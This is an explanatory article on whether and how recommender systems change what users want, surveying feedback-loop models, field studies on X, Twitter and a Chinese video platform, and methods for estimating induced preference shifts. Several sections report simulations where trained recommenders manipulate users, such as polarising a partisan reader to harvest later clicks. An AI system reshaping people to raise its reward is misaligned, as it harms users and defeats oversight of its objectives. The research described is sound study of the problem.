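# Measuring and Valuing the Harm When Recommendation Systems Change What People Want

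## What does it mean for a recommender to change what someone wants?

A recommender selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Recommenders assemble the feeds of Facebook, X and TikTok, the rows of films on Netflix and the product suggestions on Amazon. Most of their designers have treated a user's tastes as fixed and left the system to discover them. A smaller body of research, much of it since 2019, examines whether the system changes the tastes it is meant to learn. If it does, researchers need ways to detect and measure the change. They also face a philosophical problem, because a person may be happy with how they have changed, and it is then unclear in what sense the change could be a harm.

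### How a recommender works

X, formerly Twitter, is a concrete example because it has published large parts of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced how the 2025 version builds the "For You" feed. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability of 15 responses to each post, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step mixes the highest-scoring posts with advertisements.

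The score is S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of response k and wₖ is its weight. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probability is a forecast about the user, while the weight is the company's judgement of how much that response is worth. X's 2023 system gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. An invented post with a 2% chance of a reply, 3% of a repost and 10% of a like would score 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.35. A second invented post, with chances of 0.5%, 5% and 30%, would score about 0.27 and rank below it. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. With the other two weights unchanged, the scores become 0.18 and about 0.23, so the second post ranks first although nothing about the user has changed.

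These recorded responses are usually called engagement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that companies rely on engagement because they have no good way to connect one choice of post to a distant goal such as a contented user, whereas every post produces an immediate record of what the user did. Platforms predict a user's engagement from how similar users responded to similar posts. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves data on more than half a million videos, yet predictions for any one person remain poor. On most platforms, users engage with less than 1% of the posts they receive, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

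The company uses each response to retrain or update the model, so the next feed reflects what the user did with the last one. Recommenders also show unfamiliar material to test whether the user likes it. Engineers call this exploration, and it may give the user a new interest as well as reveal an old one.

### Preferences and their lookalikes

A preference is a person's ranking or valuing of some things above others. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so researchers use the word in three ways. Economists often infer preferences from choices, and say that a listener who picks one song over another reveals a preference for it. Survey researchers ask people what they prefer and record the answer as a stated preference. Modellers assume that a hidden quantity inside the person produces the choices, and then study how that quantity would behave.

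*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) shows why users' interests matter even though the recommender can't observe them. Two students, Alice and Bob, click on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely than Bob to open an article about federal politics.

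A real change in what someone chooses need not be a change in what they prefer. Ines, for example, watched mostly cooking videos on an app in March and mostly running videos by June. She may have always wanted to be fitter but thought running would ruin her knees, until a video persuaded her otherwise. That is a change of belief, and she would stop clicking if she came to distrust the video. Or her mood may have changed after a hard spring, when recipes felt like a chore and footage of someone jogging through a forest was soothing. A good holiday might then bring her back to recipes. She may also tap the running channel out of habit because it sits where her thumb rests, and a new screen layout would break that habit. Or the app may have stopped offering her cooking videos, and she would choose one if it appeared.

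The remaining possibility is that Ines now cares more about running than about cooking. With the same information, in the same mood and with both kinds of video equally easy to reach, she would now pick running, whereas in March she would have picked cooking. Strictly speaking, only this is a change of preference. One case can become another over time, since a habit that began because of an icon's position can turn into a liking.

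Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called for a new field, "preference science", to study how preferences change. They argued that people who design for behaviour change often defend it as merely influencing what others do, when new behaviour frequently creates new preferences. In their framework, preferences respond to a person's surroundings, to past behaviour, and to ability, because people tend to prefer what they find easy. The paper assembles findings from other fields and reports no experiment of its own. It defines preference very broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces liking or disliking. This includes emotional reactions, habits and some beliefs, such as beliefs about an action's consequences. A narrower definition is more useful for judging harm, because a bad habit and a changed taste need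 different remedies, and a person may reject the habit but endorse the taste.

### Feedback loops

Suppose Ines starts with a slight preference for running videos. The recommender shows her a few more of them, she picks some, and the next feed contains even more. If watching them also makes her like them more, her preference grows. This can happen without any engineer planning it or the recommender being able to predict it.

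*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) gave one of the earliest mathematical accounts of how a recommender can change a user's interests. In its model, a single user has a hidden interest μ in each item. When the recommender shows the item, the user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), which rises with interest. A click raises the interest by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. On average, repeated showings therefore push a positive interest higher and a negative interest lower. For example, suppose δ = 0.01. At an interest of 1, the chance of a click is about 0.73, so each showing raises the interest by 0.0046 on average. At −1, each showing lowers it by the same amount on average. At zero, a click has a probability of 0.5 and the expected change is zero.

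Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate when their distance from the starting point grows without limit. They proved that this happens under mild conditions if the user keeps seeing the same item. Roughly, the conditions are that interest above some threshold always has some chance of rising, and interest below it always has some chance of falling. The proof does not involve a recommender. In this model, the user's own reactions produce the drift, and the recommender affects its speed.

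Their simulation compared five rules for choosing five items at each of 5,000 steps. Even a random feed moved the user's interests, though slowly. A rule based on the user's exact current interests moved them much faster. The rule that moved them fastest served the items whose appeal grew most with each click, and it also maximised clicks over the long run. A steady supply of new items slowed the drift. Random exploration had mixed effects, since it could also uncover the items most prone to runaway interest.

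All of this rests on synthetic data, one isolated user and items that do not affect each other. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) later extended the analysis to many users. Their tastes drift towards whatever the system shows them, while the system treats those tastes as fixed. Under some conditions the recommender still learned the population's preferences correctly. The more it favoured items it already rated highly instead of trying others, the more it could polarise people. The pull towards recommended items was again an assumption of the model.

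### Training for the long run

A feedback loop can arise with a myopic recommender, whose training rewards only the next response. A long-horizon recommender, whose training rewards the total over many future steps, can also change what someone wants in another way. If showing an item today makes clicks tomorrow more likely, training can favour that item even when it loses a click today.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The incentive to change users may be hidden, meaning that it exists but the system behaves as if it didn't, because training never connects the system's present actions with later gains.

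They used a small repeated game to test how well such incentives stay hidden. Cooperating lowered the learner's reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next, so a system trained only on the current round should never cooperate. With ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. The learners now often cooperated, although the reward was the same as before. One standard learning method, set to ignore future rewards, also kept cooperating in some runs without any outer loop. Setting a system to consider only the immediate reward therefore does not guarantee that it will act that way.

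In a toy simulation of a news service, the same outer loop made predictions accurate sooner and moved users' interests faster and further. This happened only with learners whose accuracy was above 60%. Less accurate learners shifted interests less with the outer loop than without it. Krueger and colleagues built the shift into the simulation by having every article raise users' interest in its topic. They justified this with the illusory truth effect, in which repeated exposure makes a false story seem more accurate. That effect is about belief, and applying it to interest is an assumption. They also stressed that such shifts are not bad in themselves, since a collision alarm that works changes its own data by preventing crashes.

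Kasirzadeh and Evans defined this worry more precisely, calling it "user tampering". A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The definition doesn't involve intent.

Their simulation showed each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards. Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore loses 0.3 expected clicks. With 20 recommendations left, doing so gains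 clicks overall if it raises the chance of each later click by more than 1.5 percentage points. A myopic system would never accept the initial loss, but the trained system did. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out the user's politics, the next quarter showing mostly articles from the opposing side, and the second half collecting clicks from a user who was now more partisan. It did not follow this pattern with the centrist user, who was not subject to the assumed effect.

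A crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this alarming because training repeatedly produced tampering when a harmless policy would have done nearly as well. A company would also have lost little by forbidding the tactic, at least in this small simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that their model of polarisation is greatly simplified. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so we can't tell from their result which of these a real recommender would change.

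Reinforcement learning, the reward-driven training used in their simulation, is now in commercial use. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system at the video company Kuaishou that handled a quarter of all requests and raised time spent in its two apps by 0.54% and 1.24%. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) lists several similar systems, some rewarded by a learned model of preferences and others by users' direct responses. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), in most cases such models still only supply candidates to a separate ranking stage. None of this establishes tampering, because reinforcement learning can reward the next click or a month of visits, and the incentive to reshape users depends on which the developer chose.

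### What a charge of harm must establish

The simulations assume much of what a critic would have to prove about real people. Anyone who says that a recommender harmed a person by changing what they want is making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the person's preferences changed, the recommender caused the change, and the person, or someone else, is worse off as a result.

If Ines only learned that running is safe for her knees, her preferences may not have changed. If they did change, the cause may have been her sister, who took up running in April. To tell whether her feed caused the change, we need a baseline to compare it with, such as a random feed, a chronological feed, or no app. The induced preference shift is the part of the change that would not have happened under that baseline, so its size can depend on the baseline chosen. The change can also have more than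 one cause. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that many effects people blame on either algorithms or human nature come from the two together.

Another question is whether Ines is worse off. In June she may say she is delighted, and she may be healthier too, while her partner misses her cooking and is unhappy. Franklin and colleagues separate preference change as such from permissible change and from manipulation, and they would also ask how the change came about and whether she endorses her new preference.

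A case that hardly anyone would call harmful helps test these distinctions. Lankireddy and colleagues mention a listener who discovers a favourite album through a recommender. Suppose a man has played little except heavy metal since school. A streaming service adds one fado song to his weekly playlist, he plays it twice, and more follow. A year later he loves fado above everything else and has been to Lisbon to hear it. This could be the same loop that Jiang and colleagues modelled, and his tastes may have changed much more than Ines's did, so the size of a shift is a poor measure of harm. His approval is weaker evidence than it seems that the change was harmless, because it comes from a taste that the service helped to form. Someone drawn into celebrity gossip over the same year might approve just as warmly. His preferences may also never have changed. He might have loved fado at eighteen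 if anyone had played it to him, in which case the service only widened his options. His listening history would look the same either way.

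## Why can't clicks and ratings show that tastes have changed?

The fado lover's listening history is an example of what statisticians call an identification problem. Several explanations predict the same data, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them. A million more plays would give a more precise measure of his listening but leave its cause just as uncertain. Ratings are of limited help, because stars and likes can change for many of the same reasons as clicks.

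### One record, four explanations

Suppose Ines's app shows her 200 running videos and 800 cooking videos in one week of March. She clicks on 10% of each kind, so 20 of her 100 clicks are on running videos. In one week of June, she again clicks 100 times, and 60 of those clicks are on running videos.

The simplest explanation is that her tastes haven't changed, but the app now shows her 600 running videos and 400 cooking videos. She still clicks on 10% of each.

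Suppose an app shows a user the same mix of videos in April as in March, but her click rates change to 30% for running videos and 5% for cooking videos. At least three things could explain this. She may have known running videos only as shoe reviews in March, then saw a film of a mountain race in April and loved it, as she would have in March had anyone shown it to her. She may want to get fit and expect the app to repeat whatever she clicks on, so she opens running videos that bore her and scrolls past recipes she would enjoy. Or she may have known both kinds well in March and preferred cooking, and now prefer running.

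| | Running / cooking videos shown | Click rate, running / cooking | Clicks, running / cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200 / 800 | 10% / 10% | 20 / 80 |
| June: only the feed changed | 600 / 400 | 10% / 10% | 60 / 40 |
| June: discovery, strategy or a new taste | 200 / 800 | 30% / 5% | 60 / 40 |
| June: a mixture | 500 / 500 | 12% / 8% | 60 / 40 |

The ratio of running clicks to cooking clicks rose sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. This ratio equals the ratio of running to cooking videos shown multiplied by the ratio of their click rates. In the mixed case, the change in videos shown accounts for a factor of 4, and the change in Ines's click rates accounts for a factor of 1.5.

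A company can make this calculation if it logs what it showed Ines as well as what she clicked on, but it needs other data to explain a higher click rate. Strategic clicking should fade if Ines knows that her clicks won't affect later feeds. To test for discovery, the company would need to know how she would have responded in March to videos she never saw. It could estimate this if it had shown a random selection of running films to similar users at the time. The case for a new taste is strongest if Ines had already tried both kinds of video by March and chose differently in June, with both kinds equally available each time and no further consequences to her choice. Even then, a new belief, a mood or a habit could explain the change. Researchers can also estimate hidden preferences with a statistical model of how people choose, but the estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

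### When the recommender has changed

Counting running videos isn't enough, because some suit Ines better than others. If the app gets better at picking the ones she likes, her click rate rises even though her tastes haven't changed.

Something like this may have happened on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which ran a campaign against late-night use from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a clip.

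The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During the campaign week, night use was 14.75% higher in the group with boosted clips, and total use was 2.18% higher. Most people in that group never received a clip. Among those who received one because of the boost, night use rose by an estimated 93%. Eight weeks later, after the boost had ended, the group's night use was still 3.6% higher. The effect on total use lasted about six weeks.

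Luo and colleagues think the clips accidentally tested users' interest in celebrities. The recommender had underestimated that interest for some users, raised its estimate after they responded, and kept serving related material. Over the next eight weeks, the shares of games, anime and sports in these users' feeds were between 1% and 4% higher than in the control group's, while the shares of books, cars and music were lower.

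The clips might instead have worked like advertisements and changed what users wanted. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated the number of videos recommended from the fraction that users played. The share of recommendations rose most for categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign. The fraction played also rose, but it did so in almost all categories, without the link to celebrity content that an advertising effect should have produced. The researchers concluded that the recommender had also become better at choosing videos within each category.

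This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Random assignment shows that the campaign raised use, but not how much of the rise came from changes in the recommender and how much from changes in the users. Nobody surveyed the users about their tastes. In the later weeks, celebrity entertainment gained only 0.58% in the feed while games gained 3.89%, which is odd if the recommender had mainly learned about celebrities. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because people acting from habit should repeat old viewing patterns, but people can get into the habit of staying up late without watching any particular topic. An analyst with only the viewing histories would see people watching later at night and watching more about games, and could easily mistake the effects of a retrained recommender for a change in its users.

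### Clicks meant for the algorithm

Users know that recommenders track their behaviour, and some change how they behave as a result. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes naive users from strategic ones. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way is most satisfying at that moment. A strategic user tries to maximise total satisfaction over all future recommendations, and so may accept a little less satisfaction now to get a better feed later.

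They tested for this with 750 people and a music player they had built. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the researchers only wanted to learn about musical preferences. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the system learned. The descriptions did not affect which songs it played. People who read that the system mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly used listening time. Expecting personal recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure.

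In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did this kind of thing on real platforms. Some ignored songs or videos they liked, to avoid getting too many like them. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a majority of the 100 people surveyed had also deliberately tried to shape their own recommendations. One had ignored something hoping the platform would show it less to other people.

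The music experiment shows that people's ratings depend on how they think the system works. If a rumour spread that likes had started to matter more, a platform's records could change in a week without anyone's taste changing. The size of this distortion is unclear, because someone who presses "like" more often may still press it only for songs they like.

### What people respond to and what they value

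People also respond sincerely to things they don't value, for example by replying in anger. Some of the best recent evidence comes from X.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers calculated rank correlations for each person, which are +1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was +0.30 between people's own values and the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 between their own values and the values that the "For You" algorithm favoured when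 it selected from those posts. This second correlation was lower for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

The posts that people liked or reposted generally matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, so likes and reposts don't explain the mismatch. For replies, the correlations were near zero (−0.07 among Democrats and +0.06 among Republicans). Replies made up 6.8% of responses, but X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the system then shows them more of these posts.

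They have not tested this causally, and their data on individual responses cover only 149 participants. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, overstates the result by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Users were less likely to like or repost such content. X has also changed since 2024. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in response to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the system no longer favours replies in this way. He said the company had found that angry replies brought people more such posts, and that a large boost for replies to friends had sharply reduced the problem.

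A post can clash with someone's values and still be one they want to see. Someone who ranks caring above security may still want to know about a burglary on their street. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten tweets at the top of the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including a direct question about whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

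Users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary), but they wanted the engagement-ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed. Time spent therefore suggests that users preferred the engagement ranking, even though they said they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed.

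Following people's stated wishes also had drawbacks. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user had said they most wanted. It contained less anger and less partisan material, largely because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side hardly fell. The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per person, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

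How much people enjoy recommendations doesn't reliably show what they value either. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual wants and enjoyed them more, but they did not feel better off and were less willing to pay for the service. Ratings of individual posts can also miss what people value in a feed as a whole. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged the whole feed by its diversity and its balance of perspectives.

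These studies compared what people did with what they said they valued or wanted at about the same time, so none of them tracked how a person's preferences changed. But a gap between the two makes any later change in behaviour harder to interpret. If a user replies to twice as many political posts in June as in March, they may have come to like politics, or they may have come to loathe it and be unable to leave bad arguments unanswered.

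### Finding out what one likes

Jiang and colleagues assumed that seeing an item repeatedly changes a person's interest in it. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, instead assume that tastes never change, but that people have to learn their own tastes from experience.

Each item i has a fixed true value βᵢ for the person. An experience that combines items in amounts xᵢ gives satisfaction

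u = α + Σ xᵢβᵢ + ε,

where α is a known baseline and ε is chance variation. The person remembers every experience and uses least squares, a standard statistical method, to estimate how much each item contributes. When an experience is better or worse than expected, they revise these estimates. How they divide the surprise among the items depends on which items they have previously had together.

Suppose every running video Ines sees has electronic music on it. The running and the music are each worth 1 to her, but she believes the running is worth 1.2 and the music 0.8. Leaving out the baseline, she expects a clip that is half of each to give her 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, and on average it does, so she has no reason to correct either estimate, however many clips she watches. A silent running video would give her 1 instead of the 1.2 she expected, and she would start to correct her estimates.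 A recommender can therefore keep people mistaken about what they like without changing their tastes.

A person's estimates of how much they like things can also change in ways that look like a change of taste. In an example from Della Lena and colleagues, a person has tried each of four items once alone, and has also tried the first with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth. They try the first item again and enjoy it one unit more than expected. Under the model's updating rule, their estimate rises by 0.38 for the first item and 0.06 for the third, and falls by 0.15 for the second and 0.03 for the fourth. The estimate for the second falls because the person now credits the first with more of the pleasure they got from the pair. Surveys before and after would show four changed ratings, although the person's true tastes had not changed.

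People learn fastest in this model when they meet items one at a time and equally often. Even then, after t experiences of equal size with n items, the expected total squared error is σ²n²/t, where σ² is the variance of the chance term. Doubling the number of items therefore quadruples the experiences needed for the same total error. A provider that knows nothing about the person's tastes can slow learning most by repeating the combination that already dominates their history. Della Lena and colleagues compare this repetition to recommenders that favour popular items. Combinations that break up the usual pairings speed up learning.

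This is a theoretical result about a person with perfect memory and a good grasp of statistics. It assumes fixed tastes, so it is not evidence that real tastes are fixed. But its long-run predictions differ from those of Jiang and colleagues' model. If people are only discovering their tastes, two people with the same tastes but different feeds should end up agreeing once both have tried everything separately and often enough. If exposure changes tastes, they may keep disagreeing. To test this, researchers could give similar people different feeds for several months and then let all of them sample the same wide range of items. If differences in what they liked then disappeared, that would suggest they had only been discovering their tastes. Lasting differences would suggest that the feeds had changed their tastes. However, the sampling could itself change people's tastes.

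### Asking can change the answer

Surveys have a similar weakness. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling one they already have. More people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. People can also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A platform that used star ratings in March and a choice between two videos in June could find an apparent change in taste that came entirely from the switch in method.

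Effects like these may last only while the person is answering the question. Choosing can have a longer effect. After people pick one of two options, they often value it more and the rejected one less. According to Kanwal and Tran, this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain, which is likely when a recommender has just shown someone something unfamiliar.

Suppose a researcher asks Ines in March whether she prefers running or cooking videos. She has never thought about it, says running, and starts to notice running videos more. By June she prefers them, partly because of the survey. Researchers could check for this by asking a random half of users in March and everyone in June. If the two halves give different answers in June, the March question had an effect. But the users not asked in March would have no earlier answers, so researchers would have to estimate their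 starting preferences from the other half, whose March answers might already reflect the wording of the question.

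## Compared with what, and how large is the shift?

To measure an induced preference shift, we have to estimate both the preferences a person has now and those the same person would have had with a different feed. Clicks are a poor guide to the first, and there is no record of the second. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) set out the first worked method for estimating both. They wanted companies to use it before releasing a new recommender, to judge the likely changes in users' preferences and train the system to avoid the worrying ones.

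### Predicting the tastes a new recommender would produce

The method represents a user's preferences as a vector (a list of numbers) u, and each item as a vector x of the same length. The item's value to the user is u·x, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose each vector has two entries, one for cooking and one for running. A user with tastes (0.8, 0.2) values a pure running video, (0, 1), at 0.2, and a video about what marathon runners eat, (0.5, 0.5), at 0.5.

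At each step the recommender shows a selection of items and the user picks one. Carroll and colleagues assume they know the rule by which preferences lead to choices. Under this rule, the probability of picking an item is proportional to its share of the selection multiplied by e^(βu·x), where β sets how reliably the user picks what they value. If half the videos are about cooking and half about running, the user above picks cooking about 65% of the time when β is 1, and 92% of the time when β is 4.

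Without this assumption, many combinations of tastes and clicking habits would fit the same record. If Ines clicks on running videos only to train her app, the rule wrongly counts those clicks as signs that she likes them. Carroll and colleagues tried a rule that was somewhat wrong, and their estimates of preferences stayed close to the best possible ones. A wrong rule also predicted choices less accurately, so a company could compare several rules and keep the most accurate, although that would not help if two rules predicted the same choices from different tastes.

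The next step is to train a neural network on past selections and choices, without any data on the preferences themselves. At each point in a user's history, the network assigns probabilities to the preferences the user might have, and the choice rule uses these to predict the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what users did.

To test a new recommender, the researchers give the network a user's history and have the recommender select items to show. The network predicts how likely the user is to pick each item, and the researchers draw one pick at random from those probabilities. They add it to the history as if it had happened and repeat these steps. Many runs give a range of possible future preferences for each user, and combining users gives a forecast for the whole population. The forecast is least reliable when the new recommender behaves unlike any the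 company has used before, because the network was not trained on comparable histories.

### Scoring the change

Carroll and colleagues listed a few preference changes that they were willing to call "safe shifts" and measured how far a recommender moved its users' preferences from them, rather than trying to define a bad change. The simplest safe shift is no shift, which makes the user's starting preferences the baseline. They call this choice very crude, since people's preferences change even without a recommender.

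Their other baseline is the natural preference shift, which is ideally how someone's preferences would develop if they could take in all the available content and had full control over their own development. Nobody is in that position, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a random feed, which at least prevents the recommender from steering. In later work, Carroll and others compared eight objectives, one of which was to serve the preferences a user would have had under such a feed.

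The distance from a safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ],

where xₜ is the item the user chose at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step under the recommender, uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what the preferences would have been under the baseline, and E is the average over chance. The formula compares how much the user values what they are watching with how much their baseline self would have valued the same items.

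Suppose a user's tastes in two topics have moved from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), and the user now watches only the second topic. Each item is worth 0.8 by the new tastes and 0.2 by the starting ones, so each step adds 0.6 to the score, and ten steps add 6. The score is the same whether the second topic is outrage or opera. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin have objected that this kind of measure leaves out whether the user wanted to change.

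The score also depends on what the user happens to watch. The table compares the score with the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the old and new tastes.

| Change in tastes | What the user watches | Score per step | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) | Second topic only | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) | First topic only | −0.6 | 0.85 |
| (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) | Both equally often | 0 | 0.85 |
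| (0.6, 0.4) to (0.6, 0) | First topic only | 0 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the feed offers only the topic the user now likes less, and the score is negative because the old self would have enjoyed these items more. The score is therefore not a true distance, which can't be negative. Negative steps can also cancel positive ones, as in the third row, so a total of zero doesn't mean that nothing changed. The last row might describe someone who watches only cooking videos and gradually loses all interest in local news. The loss adds nothing to the score because they never choose local news. A new desire for something the feed never supplied would also add nothing.

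Weighting the change by what people watch is meant to emphasise shifts that affect daily life. If someone never hears yodelling, a change in their opinion of it affects their daily life much less than a shift towards what fills their evenings. But the lost interest in local news could be the more serious change, and a company relying on this score alone would not find it.

### The simulated users

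Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could not have checked its preference estimates against real people's true preferences. They represented each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user was the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it ranged from 1 when they matched to −1 when they were opposite. The users' preferences started close to 130°.

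The researchers designed this world to reward manipulation. They made users' choices more predictable in some parts of the circle than in others, with one peak at 80° (β = 1) and a higher one at 270° (β = 4). A user at 270° nearly always picks something they value, so a recommender gets more reward by moving users there.

The rule by which the users changed came from economics. In Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When someone considers adopting a new worldview, they judge the life that would follow partly by their current outlook and partly by the new one. A trait called mindset flexibility sets the weights. In the formula that Bernheim and colleagues use, the value of switching is

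(1 − λ)U(new, a) + λU(current, a),

where a is what the person would do after switching, U is how good that looks under each worldview, and λ is the weight on the current one.

Suppose Ines values cooking videos at 0.8 and running videos at 0.2, but could come to value running at 0.8 and cooking at 0.2. Carroll and colleagues set λ, the weight on a person's current tastes, to 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for the new tastes. If her app offers both kinds of video, keeping her tastes and watching cooking is worth 0.8, while switching and watching running is worth 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so she has no reason to switch. If she expects the app to offer only running, keeping her tastes is worth 0.2 and switching is still worth 0.26, so she has a reason to switch even though the app has shown her nothing good about running.

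The simulated users followed a looser version of this rule, in which they were more likely, but not certain, to adopt a more convenient set of preferences. They also expected future feeds to contain even more of the current feed's main topic. After a feed that was 60% running and 40% cooking, they would expect about 77% running next time.

Other simulations make different assumptions. In *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for studying the effects of recommenders, a user's tastes can shift towards the item they have just chosen. Suppose Ines's feed is mostly running videos but she picks one about cooking. Under the *T-RECS* rule her tastes move towards cooking, while under the rule of Carroll and colleagues the feed moves them towards running. Carroll and colleagues improve on earlier work by training a network to learn how users change instead of assuming it, but all its training data came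 from simulated users who followed one invented rule.

### What the simulation found

The researchers compared myopic recommenders with long-horizon ones, training each with and without a penalty for moving users away from the safe shifts. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences. The researchers call the value under users' current preferences "engagement", although here it is a hidden value and not a record of clicks.

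| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural-shift preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender scored best when judged by users' current preferences and worst by the other two standards. It gathered users near one point on the circle, far from where they had begun, while users with a random feed drifted mostly the other way. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less strongly. Subtracting each baseline column from the first column puts the unpenalised long-horizon recommender 7.57 from the starting preferences and 8.58 from the natural shifts. For the unpenalised myopic recommender, both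 distances are about 3.7.

In the slides for their conference talk, Carroll and colleagues labelled the two ends of the preference scale "sensationalized news" and "dry journalism". These labels make the drift look alarming, but the simulation contains only angles, and swapping the labels would not change any number in the table.

The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum of the three columns. This amounts to maximising engagement minus a penalty on each distance. If the penalty weights are v and w, the goal is

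engagement − v × (engagement − starting value) − w × (engagement − natural value),

and setting both weights to one third leaves a third of each column.

With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender moved users much less. Its distance from the natural shifts fell to 0.71, and its distance from the starting preferences was −0.93. The negative figure means that the items suited users' starting preferences better than their current ones. A designer who rewards closeness to old preferences in this way can end up with a system that neglects what users want now.

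Simulated engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but few companies would consider it slight. Kuaishou thought gains of around 1% in viewing time were worth reporting. The 30% figure can't be used to predict what a real platform would lose, because it depends on how much the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation.

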